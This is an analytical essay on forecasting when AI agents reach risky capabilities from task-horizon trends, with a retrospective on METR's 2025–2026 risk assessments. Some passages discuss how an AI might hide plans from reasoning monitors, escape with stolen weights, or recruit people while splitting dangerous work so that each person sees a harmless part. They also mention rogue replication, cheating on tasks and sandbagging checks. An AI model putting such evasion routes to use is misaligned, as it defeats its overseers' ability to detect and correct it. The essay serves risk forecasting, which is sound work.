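The trend is least useful where agents do almost as well on long tasks as on short ones. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found this pattern across thousands of text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience in each job rated answers from more than 40 models on a scale of 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more counted as a success, meaning a manager would accept the work without edits as at least minimally sufficient.

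Across more than 17,000 ratings, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.31, which would reduce a 60% success rate by less than eight percentage points. The slope is about 0.09 per doubling of length, compared with METR's 0.6. METR considers a horizon meaningless for a benchmark if most models have slopes below 0.25.

The reason is easiest to see from what happens when a model improves slightly. If its log-odds of success rise by the same amount on every task, the horizon grows by:

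$$\text{doublings of the horizon} = \frac{\text{rise in log-odds}}{\text{slope per doubling}}$$

With a small slope, even a tiny improvement produces a huge increase in the horizon. The table compares the two slopes:

| | METR's tasks (slope 0.6) | Workplace tasks (slope 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in horizon when success on a typical task rises from 50% to 58% | 1.4-fold | Tenfold |
| Success on month-long tasks with a horizon of a work-week | 22% | 45% |
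| Length of the 80% horizon compared with the 50% horizon | One-fifth | About 1/30,000 |

When an agent's horizon on METR's tasks grows from a week to a month, the agent goes from usually failing at month-long tasks to succeeding at half of them. On the workplace tasks, the same growth raises its success rate at month-long tasks only from 45% to 50%, so a forecaster who calculated when the horizon will reach a month would be dating a small change in the agent's performance.

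Nguyen and Fithian turn this into a general test. If a newer AI has a much longer horizon than an older one, the forecaster should compare their success rates on tasks of each horizon's length. If the newer AI does only slightly better at both lengths, its longer horizon is weak evidence about its abilities.

The length of a video is a poor measure of the work needed to answer a question about it, because a question about an hour-long film may depend on the same few moments as a question about a short clip. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video.

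Horizons on the workplace tasks also depend heavily on the quality standard. In spring 2024, leading models had a 50% horizon of about three hours for minimally sufficient work. Mertens and colleagues found that requiring average quality, one point higher on the scale, cut it to nine minutes. For superior quality, the models' success rate did not exceed 50% at any task length.

The same data give a doubling time of 3.8 months, close to METR's, but Mertens and colleagues warn that when the curve is nearly flat, almost no improvement can produce a very short doubling time. They prefer to track success rates. By that measure, progress looks much slower, with the failure rate halving every 2.4 to 3.2 years. On tasks that take people 24 hours, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. If the failure rate keeps halving at the pace estimated for tasks of that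 length, success would reach 80% around the end of 2028.

These results do not show that METR's curve is wrong for software. The workplace slope for computer and mathematical jobs was only 0.25 per tenfold increase, flatter than the average, so the difference from METR's curve probably comes more from the kind of test than from the field. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for a written answer. That removes much of what makes a long project hard, such as finding the information and recovering from early mistakes. The raters also estimated the task lengths, and random errors in those estimates would flatten the curve further.

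### Persuasion and running organisations

The workplace study comes closest to measuring the office side of these skills. Raters accepted 53% of answers on management tasks and 63% on sales tasks, and the effect of task length was too small to distinguish from zero for sales tasks. But writing a plan that a manager would accept is only a small part of running an organisation, and the study left out work that depends on repeated exchanges with other people.

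Such work is also hard to measure in hours. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* contrasts several kinds of difficulty, including the physical difficulty of digging a canal across Mexico and the interpersonal difficulty of convincing Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine. Its author doubts that a single unit of time can measure them all. A skilled negotiator could spend 1,000 hours trying to persuade Putin and fail, while someone with the right connections might need one conversation.

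For persuasion, a forecaster can sometimes replace the horizon with a success rate. If a scenario requires an AI to convince one employee in 100 to reveal a password, the forecaster would measure the share of people who agree and compare it with the share a skilled human could convince. If the scenario requires convincing one particular head of state, there is no group of similar cases to measure, and the trend cannot supply a date.

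### Planning without written reasoning

Some scenarios require an AI to make plans without its developer noticing. Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so a developer can read that text or have another model check it. To hide a plan from these checks, an AI may need to work it out without writing it down.

*Think Fast* (2026) compares how fast horizons grow with and without written reasoning. Without it, horizons doubled about every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's tasks. Over two years, that is about a fourfold increase instead of a sixteenfold one, so the gap between what models can do with and without written reasoning keeps widening.

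As an invented example, suppose a concealed plan would take a person an hour to work out, and today's models can manage five minutes of such work without writing anything down. Going from five minutes to an hour takes 3.6 doublings, or 44 months at the slower rate and 21 months at the faster one. If the rest of the scenario depends on software skills that arrive in 2027, the hidden planning would delay it for years.

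The slower rate applies only while somebody is reading the AI's reasoning. An AI running on stolen weights could write out its plans freely. An AI might also plan in notes that nobody checks, or phrase its reasoning so that it looks harmless. Developers could also end the delay by building models that do long reasoning internally, without readable text. A forecaster should therefore use the 373-day doubling time for an AI that plans under effective monitoring, and the ordinary trend for one that plans after an escape.

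### Laboratory work

Physical work has no comparable trend. Self-driving is the only physical task in METR's comparison, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for robots. A person can pick up an unfamiliar object in a second, but a machine that assembles car parts all day may fail to do it.

An AI without a robot could instead guide a person through the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. However, the technology news site DIGIT reports that UK AISI found AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

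The randomised trial is better evidence about whether novices can complete a set of laboratory tasks, because it assigned AI help at random. But its non-significant result does not rule out a moderate benefit, and the models it tested were more than a year old by the end of 2026. The trial also measured people's success with AI help, not the length of task an AI could do alone, so it gives neither a horizon nor a doubling time. A forecaster has to use other evidence to estimate the arrival date of a scenario that depends on laboratory work. Physical work also involves delays that a better AI cannot remove, such as waiting for cells to grow.

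### The slowest necessary field sets the date

The rule for the four parts of rogue replication, to date each one and use the latest, also applies to a scenario that needs several fields. METR makes the same point about automating AI research or the economy, where the date probably depends on progress in the last skills to be automated. As a formula:

$$\text{scenario date} = \max_f\left(\text{start}_f + D_f \log_2\frac{R_f}{h_f}\right)$$

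For each field *f*, *R* is the required horizon, *h* is the measured horizon at the starting date, and *D* is the doubling time. Take an invented scenario with three tasks, each at a 50% success rate:

| Task | Measured horizon | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month of software development | 40 hours (November 2026) | 4 months | July 2027 |
| A work-week of intrusion | 3 hours (February 2026) | 5.7 months | November 2027 |
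| A work-week of operating office programs | 2 minutes (March 2025) | 4 months | August 2028 |

The scenario's date is August 2028. Faster progress in software would not change it, but a six-month doubling time for computer use would move it to April 2030. The forecaster should therefore spend the most effort on the slowest field, which often has the least data.

Taking the latest of several central estimates also gives too early a date when the estimates are close together. If three fields progress independently and each has an even chance of reaching the required task length by January 2029, the chance that all three have reached it by then is one in eight. In practice, the same new models drive progress in all three, so the chance is somewhere between one in eight and one in two.

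A field affects the date only if the AI cannot avoid working in it. The agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* often avoided clicking through programs as a person would. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces instead, and agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the runs examined. If the AI in the invented scenario could do all its office work this way, the date would return to November 2027.

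An AI could also get around a slow field by using people. If it cannot do laboratory work, it could pay a technician, and if it cannot enter a building, it could persuade an employee to go in. This is a serious objection to dating a scenario by its slowest field, because human organisations constantly buy skills they lack. But the forecaster then has to date the tasks that replace the hard one: getting money, finding someone suitable, giving instructions and checking the result.

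These tasks may take a person only a few hours for an ordinary service, such as having a standard part made, and agents may already be able to do them. Hiring is much harder when the work would alarm the person doing it. The biology trial suggests that AI guidance did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025, so an AI of that generation would have needed trained people, who are more likely to recognise a dangerous request. The AI could reduce the risk of being recognised by splitting the work among people who each see a harmless part, but planning the work and putting the parts together would again be a long task.

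When a slow field determines the arrival date, the forecaster should therefore give one date for an AI that does everything itself and another for an AI that hires people where it can. The second, earlier date is the better estimate if the only slow task is one that many people would do for pay without asking questions.

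## Adding the waiting time that faster work cannot remove

The dates so far mark when an agent could do the work in a scenario. The scenario may finish much later, because some steps involve waiting for something other than the agent.

A hypothetical project needs 200 hours of work and three rounds of experiments, each lasting three months. A researcher who gives it two days a week spends about three months working and nine months waiting, so the project takes about a year. The figure to compare with agents' task horizon is the 200 hours of human working time. At the central doubling time of four months, agents would go from 40 hours in November 2026 to 200 hours in late August 2027. An agent that started the project then could not finish before late May 2028, because the experiments would still take nine months.

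Task horizons give no information about this second date. METR (2026) acknowledges in a July note that its method doesn't fully specify how much calendar time an agent may use, or how much computing power for experiments.

### The minimum duration

The shortest time in which an agent could finish is:

$$\text{minimum calendar time} = W + \frac{H}{s}$$

*W* is the unavoidable waiting time, *H* is the human working time and *s* is how many times faster than a person the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete, so 5 is a plausible value for *s*. The table shows results for 5 and 50, on the assumption that agents work day and night.

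| Worker | Time spent working | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, two days a week | 12.5 weeks | 9 months | About 12 months |
| Person, full time | 5 weeks | 9 months | About 10 months |
| Agent, 5 times human speed | 40 hours | 9 months | 9 months and 2 days |
| Agent, 50 times human speed | 4 hours | 9 months | 9 months and 4 hours |

Making the agent ten times faster saves 36 hours out of nine months. The part of a job that cannot go faster limits the gain on the whole. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Liang bases his model of people directing agents on it. Waiting takes up three-quarters of the part-time researcher's year, so even an infinitely fast agent would finish the year's work only 1.33 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.75).

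*W* includes only waits that have to follow one another. If none of the three experiments depended on the others' results, an agent with enough equipment could run them all at once, and *W* would fall to three months. *H* should also leave out any work the agent can do while it waits.

Waiting also increases the time lost when an attempt fails. If each attempt at the project has an independent 50% chance of success, and the agent learns of a failure only at the end, it needs two attempts on average and waits an average of 18 months instead of nine. The forecaster should therefore require a higher success rate for tasks with long waits, unless the agent can run several attempts in parallel.

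### What shortens each kind of delay

| Cause of the delay | Faster work | Parallel work | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs and experiments | Shortens only the work between runs | Helps unless one run builds on another | Helps if there are chips to buy or rent |
| Biological and chemical processes | No effect | Helps with independent trials | Pays for more trials, but rarely for quicker ones |
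| Construction and manufacture | Shortens only the design | Helps in part | Helps in part |
| Earning money | Helps if customers pay by result | Helps if there are enough customers | Loans can replace earnings |
| Trust, hiring and official decisions | Little effect | Helps if any one of several people will do | Sometimes helps |

Biological processes are the hardest to speed up. A study of a drug's effects after a year takes at least a year. Liang points out that even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years.

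Construction is more flexible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two examples of very large data centres. The developer Crusoe aimed to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion cluster was expected to take four to five years. Epoch thinks the typical figure is closer to two years, because builders can put up several buildings at once. A major upgrade to a chip factory also takes about two years. Renting existing capacity can avoid some of these delays, but not if the scenario needs more than anyone has built.

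An agent that earns its own money has to find customers, deliver the work and wait for payment. Working faster shortens the delivery but not the wait for payment. At the scale of a whole company, revenue from AI pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this loop is already operating, but they leave the larger economic loops out of their main calculation, partly because they would be slower than AI improving its own algorithms.

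Trust often depends on a record that takes time to build. If a customer wants to see a year of reliable service before signing a large contract, an agent cannot shorten that year by working faster. It could approach a hundred customers and start with the least cautious, but this does not help when the scenario needs one particular regulator or employer to agree. The best guide to such a delay is how long similar decisions have taken in the past, since the people deciding will still work at human speed.

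### Computing power and the speed of AI research

Most of the waiting in AI research is for experiments, which need a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and that the rest went into experiments. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although he thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

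METR saw a similar pattern when it had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks many of these experiments were wasteful because the agents had constant access to powerful hardware.

More chips allow more experiments at once, but they do not shorten every experiment. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that experiments have "serial depth", meaning some of their computations must wait for earlier ones. Only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten that sequence. He compares AI research to a robot factory whose productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers join, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

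The open question is how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for almost any shortage, but if it is below 1, progress eventually reaches a ceiling set by the available computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from how four AI companies changed their mix of researchers and computing power as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research computing, *σ* was 2.58. But leading models grew so much over those years that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even though computing power got cheaper. After adjusting for this, Whitfill and Wu got a *σ* of −0.10, which is statistically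 indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

The data cannot show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always one-third of its training computing. That assumption conflicts with the 90% estimate for OpenAI, which implies that experiments used nine times as much computing as final training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect *σ*, but a change in the true ratio over the years would. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

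*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 note from the research organisation Forethought, works out what a value slightly below 1 would mean. With *σ* at 0.83 and computing power fixed, research could never go more than about 30 times as fast as today. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the formula is:

$$\text{speed-up} = \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,n^{-0.2}\right)^{-5}$$

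Here *n* is the factor by which research labour has grown. Ten times as much labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it about ten times as fast, and no amount makes it more than 32 times as fast. At that maximum speed, research that now takes a year would take less than two weeks, so a limit on computing power does not by itself imply a slow scenario.

Current speed-ups are far below that. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the research labour, and progress also depends on experiments, larger training runs and more data. By October, METR estimated that AI was making progress at Anthropic about twice as fast.

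Whether the acceleration could sustain itself is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. The 49% that Tadepalli calculated may be too high, because the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

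Small experiments can also mislead. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, reports that some new algorithms worked at large scale but not at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this makes an intelligence explosion without extra hardware less likely, but thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow only modestly in that time, so larger scale can explain little of the measured gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the case for a computing bottleneck "suggestive" but the evidence for it "shaky", and both words apply to all these estimates.

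### When computing power slows the trend itself

A shortage of computing power could also delay the date when agents become capable. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive that the growth of task horizons must be proportional to the growth of computing power. If computing power grew at half its usual exponential rate, task horizons would double every eight months instead of every four, and a work-year horizon would arrive in August 2030 instead of October 2028. Their model rules out AI research that accelerates without more computing power, so the result is best treated as a pessimistic case.

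Deliberate limits could have a similar effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move computing power from making AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example starts at 64%, so the cap would cut that share by about three quarters.

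The measured doubling time already includes the months that developers spent waiting for past training runs and new chips, so adding waiting time to the date when agents could automate AI research would count it twice. Waiting time matters for the next step, when the automated researchers have to train a stronger successor.

### Slow feedback as a brake on skill

Waiting can also make a skill harder to learn. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts with known results, and Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply to tasks where success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. A training environment that returns a result every ten minutes gives 144 results a day, while one that takes three months gives four a year. A developer can run thousands of copies of a software environment, but a thousand laboratories would cost far more.

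Slow tasks are also hard to use as tests. If a result takes three months, agents' horizons on ordinary software tasks will have grown by about 70% by the time it arrives. Even without waiting, long tasks need more computation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared 211 software and 78 cybersecurity tasks and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose with the time a person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

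Feedback in AI research can be quick or slow. METR expects that researchers can cheaply check some improvements, such as making a trained model run more efficiently. But the full effect of a new method for the first stage of training may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on computing. Small test runs provide earlier but less certain evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of research that are easy to check and then stalls on the rest. Some of the easily checked parts also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, no improvement can more than double its speed.

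Nobody has measured a doubling time for slow-feedback work, so the forecaster can again use seven months as a pessimistic value. In the invented project, agents would then reach 200 hours in late March 2028 instead of late August 2027, and the nine months of experiments would end in late December 2028. A forecaster who has already slowed the trend for messy work should not slow it again, because both corrections reflect the difficulty of training AI without quick and reliable feedback.

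### Ways around the waiting

AI may need less waiting time than people needed in the past. The researchers Forethought interviewed thought AI could reduce the number of experiments needed by designing them better and removing subtle bugs. In the invented project, planning that eliminated one of the three rounds would save three months, far more than the 36 hours saved by a tenfold increase in speed. Trammell adds that an accurate simulator would let researchers run tests in parallel that they now have to run in sequence.

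This argument is strongest in fields that already have good simulators, as much of engineering does. In other fields, somebody has to build a simulator and check it against real results, which may require many of the experiments it was meant to replace.

Some of the waiting may also be over before agents are capable of the work. People are already building the data centres that future agents will run on, so a scenario inside an AI company does not need to include the time it takes to build them. Likewise, if human researchers had completed two of the three experimental rounds by late August 2027, an agent could finish the project in late November. *W* should therefore include only the waiting that would remain when agents become capable of the work.

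Some scenarios involve hardly any waiting. If the 200 hours were all software work, an agent working at five times human speed would finish in less than two days, so the capability date would effectively be the completion date. Adding waiting time matters most for scenarios that depend on laboratories, new buildings or the consent of particular people. For those, a forecaster should give both dates, because an agent could start on the capability date even if it could not finish until much later.

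## METR's six-month risk forecasts for OpenAI models and what followed

In 2025, METR carried out most of this procedure in two risk assessments of OpenAI models. It assessed whether OpenAI's next models could be capable of AI R&D automation or rogue replication, the two precursors to catastrophe it considered. The second assessment forecast an upper limit on agents' time horizons for April 2026, which forecasters can now compare with later measurements.

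The first assessment, in August 2025, covered GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR thought it very unlikely that further "incremental development" would reach either precursor. It defined incremental development as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5. That improvement had lengthened the horizon by about half, so another of the same size would have extended it to roughly 3 hours 24 minutes.

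The definition made the forecast partly circular, as METR later acknowledged. METR had predicted that small improvements would be safe, but not whether OpenAI's next improvements would be small. In the next assessment, METR therefore asked how far OpenAI could get in six months.

### From 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours

In November 2025, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on TH1 and got a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then considered why this figure might be too low. Reviewers had found that the model cheated in 14 of 385 runs, which METR had counted as failures. Counting them as successes raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Making both changes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

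METR also checked whether the model might be underperforming on purpose. It found no sign of this in 81 records that included the model's reasoning, but called its evidence weak. Otherwise, it relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not independently verify, for example that the company had not artificially suppressed any relevant abilities. METR had introduced this checklist of assurances with GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

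METR extrapolated by resampling its data many times. Each sample gave slightly different values for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and for the growth rate of OpenAI's models over the past few years. METR extended each horizon forward at that sample's growth rate, starting 60 days before the release in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one sample in 40 exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

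A simpler calculation shows where a figure of this size comes from. Moving the start back 60 days from the model's release on 19 November leaves seven months until late April. The table extends the measured horizon and both ends of its interval over those seven months, using the two doubling times that METR had discussed in its original paper:

| Horizon at the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
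|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 5.4 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 5 hours 50 minutes | 11.7 hours | 19.6 hours |

METR's limit lies between the two values in the bottom row. It starts at the top of the measured interval and grows 2.3-fold, doubling about every six months. That assumed growth was not especially fast, so much of the forecast's caution came from uncertainty about the current horizon. The 60-day shift added about 40% at a four-month doubling time.

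METR thought most ways of extrapolating would give an upper limit below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its ceiling. The bottom right cell of the table is just under 20 hours. The ceiling did not allow for an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power, either of which could have broken the trend. METR also noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

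### Why METR considered 20 hours too short

METR began by saying that an agent at the ceiling would have less than an even chance of completing software projects that take an expert more than 20 hours. Examples include rebuilding a Flash video game just by playing it and setting up a language model service that keeps running when hardware fails. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed all five attempts at each of two projects of this length, a program that tells the user when and where to go stargazing and a text-based adventure game.

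METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or five hours at the ceiling. On METR's curve, an agent at that ceiling would fail at about 29% of tasks that take a full eight-hour workday, even with clear instructions and a program to score the result.

Agents did even worse outside the benchmark. METR noted that agents able to solve hard, hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In its early-2025 study of experienced open-source developers, AI brought little or no productivity gain even on short tasks, although the best agents had horizons of about an hour. METR therefore treated 20 hours on its tasks as an upper limit on what agents could do in real work.

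An agent that fails at more than a quarter of day-long tasks needs far too much supervision to make researchers ten times faster. METR considered such an agent even less suited to rogue replication, which would involve much more complex operations while police and fraud investigators looked for the agent. METR concluded that OpenAI's on-trend agents posed a very low risk of AI takeover over the next six months.

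Published estimates of the task horizon required to automate AI research support METR's view of the ceiling. The lowest central estimate, Jurkovic's 250 hours at 80% success, is 5.6 doublings above five hours. Even the low end of Jurkovic's range, 16 hours, is 1.7 doublings above five hours.

But METR never said what horizon would be long enough for either precursor, only what horizon it considered too short. Once agents' horizons passed 20 hours, the argument for low risk would no longer apply, but that would not show that the risk had become high. A forecaster therefore could not use the argument to calculate when a precursor would arrive.

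The link between benchmark results and real work was also a judgement based on older agents. If later agents had become much better at messy work, a 20-hour horizon on METR's tasks could have implied much more practical ability than it did in 2025.

### The horizons METR measured next

METR made its forecast for OpenAI's models on TH1, but published most of the following results on TH1.1, where Anthropic's models had the longest horizons. The table keeps these differences visible:

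| Developer | Model | Task set | Published by METR | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1 | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | TH1.1 | February 2026 | About 6 hours |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | TH1.1 | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | TH2 | November 2026 | About 40 hours |

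The GPT-5.2 figure comes from Understanding AI, which reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested the early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave its time horizon a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

OpenAI's models appear to have stayed below the 20-hour limit. METR added GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart in February and GPT-5.4 on 10 April, but did not warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable until it added Mythos Preview in May. This suggests that neither OpenAI model had come close to 20 hours.

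This evidence is incomplete because the forecast also covered models that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that spring, so it probably had that model, or something close to it, in April. METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 when it last updated the TH1.1 chart. UK AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were both well above its cybersecurity trend, so GPT-5.5's software horizon may have been close to the ceiling too.

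The 13-hour limit would have been much less secure if it had applied to the whole industry. METR first published a figure of 14 hours 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which fell below the limit, to about 12 hours, only after METR corrected a calculation error on 3 March. METR's Joel Becker, referring to the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6, told reporters that the group was "increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

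The change of task set makes the comparison even less certain. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If other strong models' horizons rose by similar amounts, 13 hours 25 minutes on TH1 corresponds to 15 to 21 hours on TH1.1, and the 20-hour ceiling to 22 to 31 hours. On that scale, Opus 4.6 was below the limit, while Mythos Preview could have been on either side of it.

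The best agents probably passed 20 hours between March and August 2026. Mythos Preview may already have done so when METR tested it in March. Counting back one doubling from 40 hours in November, at 3.6 to four months per doubling, puts the date in July or early August. A line drawn from Opus 4.6 to the November figure crosses 20 hours in June. The forecast covered the six months to May, so the industry may have reached the 20-hour ceiling before the period ended.

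METR could not have told at the time whether an agent had passed the ceiling. When it set the ceiling, it estimated the longest horizon TH1 could measure by combining the best result any agent had achieved on each task. The estimate was about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and METR considered both figures biased upwards. The ceiling was therefore higher than any horizon METR had shown it could measure, and TH1.1 was also unreliable above 16 hours. A forecaster who uses a ceiling as a safety limit needs tasks long enough to show when agents have passed it.

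### From capability limits to measured acceleration

By June 2026, METR could no longer set an upper limit on a model's abilities by testing alone. The 38 hard software tasks it gave Claude Mythos 5 were not enough, and it would have needed more hard tasks that were ready to use. METR doubted that the model could automate long research projects, based partly on the model's mistakes in open-ended work and on information from Anthropic.

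METR's later evaluations relied more on what the developer knew. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and a few tests of its own. For Claude Opus 5.5, it asked directly whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

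METR had planned part of this change before its ceiling became a problem. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) announced that it would regularly assess the risk from each company as a whole. It had previously focused on single models.

METR's most detailed result so far is its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

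METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), consistent with METR's overall estimate of about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times). The company had made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the recent gain looks too large and the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

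Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. They thought AI assistance now explained most of it, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted what it described as confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions affected them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's staff also disagreed about some of the findings. The factor of two is therefore best treated as the judgement of a well-informed outside group, partly supported by the published benchmark data.

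### Twice the progress and ten times the researcher speed

Model progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work, so researchers could work much faster while models improved only slightly faster. A twofold speed-up in model progress therefore does not mean that Anthropic is a fifth of the way to METR's threshold, which is a tenfold speed-up of researchers.

The Forethought formula for a shortage of computing power can be used to convert between research labour and the speed of progress. With its value of 0.83 for the elasticity of substitution, doubling the speed of progress takes about 4.5 times as much research labour. Ten times as much labour makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, which is within the range that would not have surprised METR. The conversion is rough, because the true elasticity is unknown and the formula treats faster researchers as equivalent to more researchers.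 If AI makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues calculate, that corresponds to about three times as much labour.

Direct estimates of the researcher speed-up are also well below tenfold. According to Anthropic's figures, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

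Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported very unlikely. Taken literally, a gain that large would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical employees lost all AI assistance but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

METR also found no sign of nearly full automation. It understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon.

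METR's doubt that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research points the same way, although METR was uncertain. It wrote its observations on 23 September, before finishing its assessment of Anthropic, and published them on 9 November. It judged the model's progress on verifiable tasks mainly from a strong result in a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and from information provided by Anthropic. METR refers readers to the Anthropic assessment for a broader view because that assessment used much more internal information.

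### How well the forecast and the ceiling did

METR's conclusion that the risk was low over those six months still looks right. Agents' time horizons reached 40 hours by November, twice the 20-hour ceiling, and METR still doubted that the strongest model it had evaluated could fully automate AI research. This supports its judgement that a 20-hour horizon was not enough. It does not show how far above 20 hours the danger begins, because METR never gave a figure that could be tested against what happened.

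The forecast largely left out an important possibility below the tenfold threshold, which is that AI can greatly speed up research before it automates all of it. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for neglecting the same possibility in a risk report from February 2026. According to METR's assessment, progress at Anthropic doubled in speed within a year of the forecast, although neither precursor had arrived.

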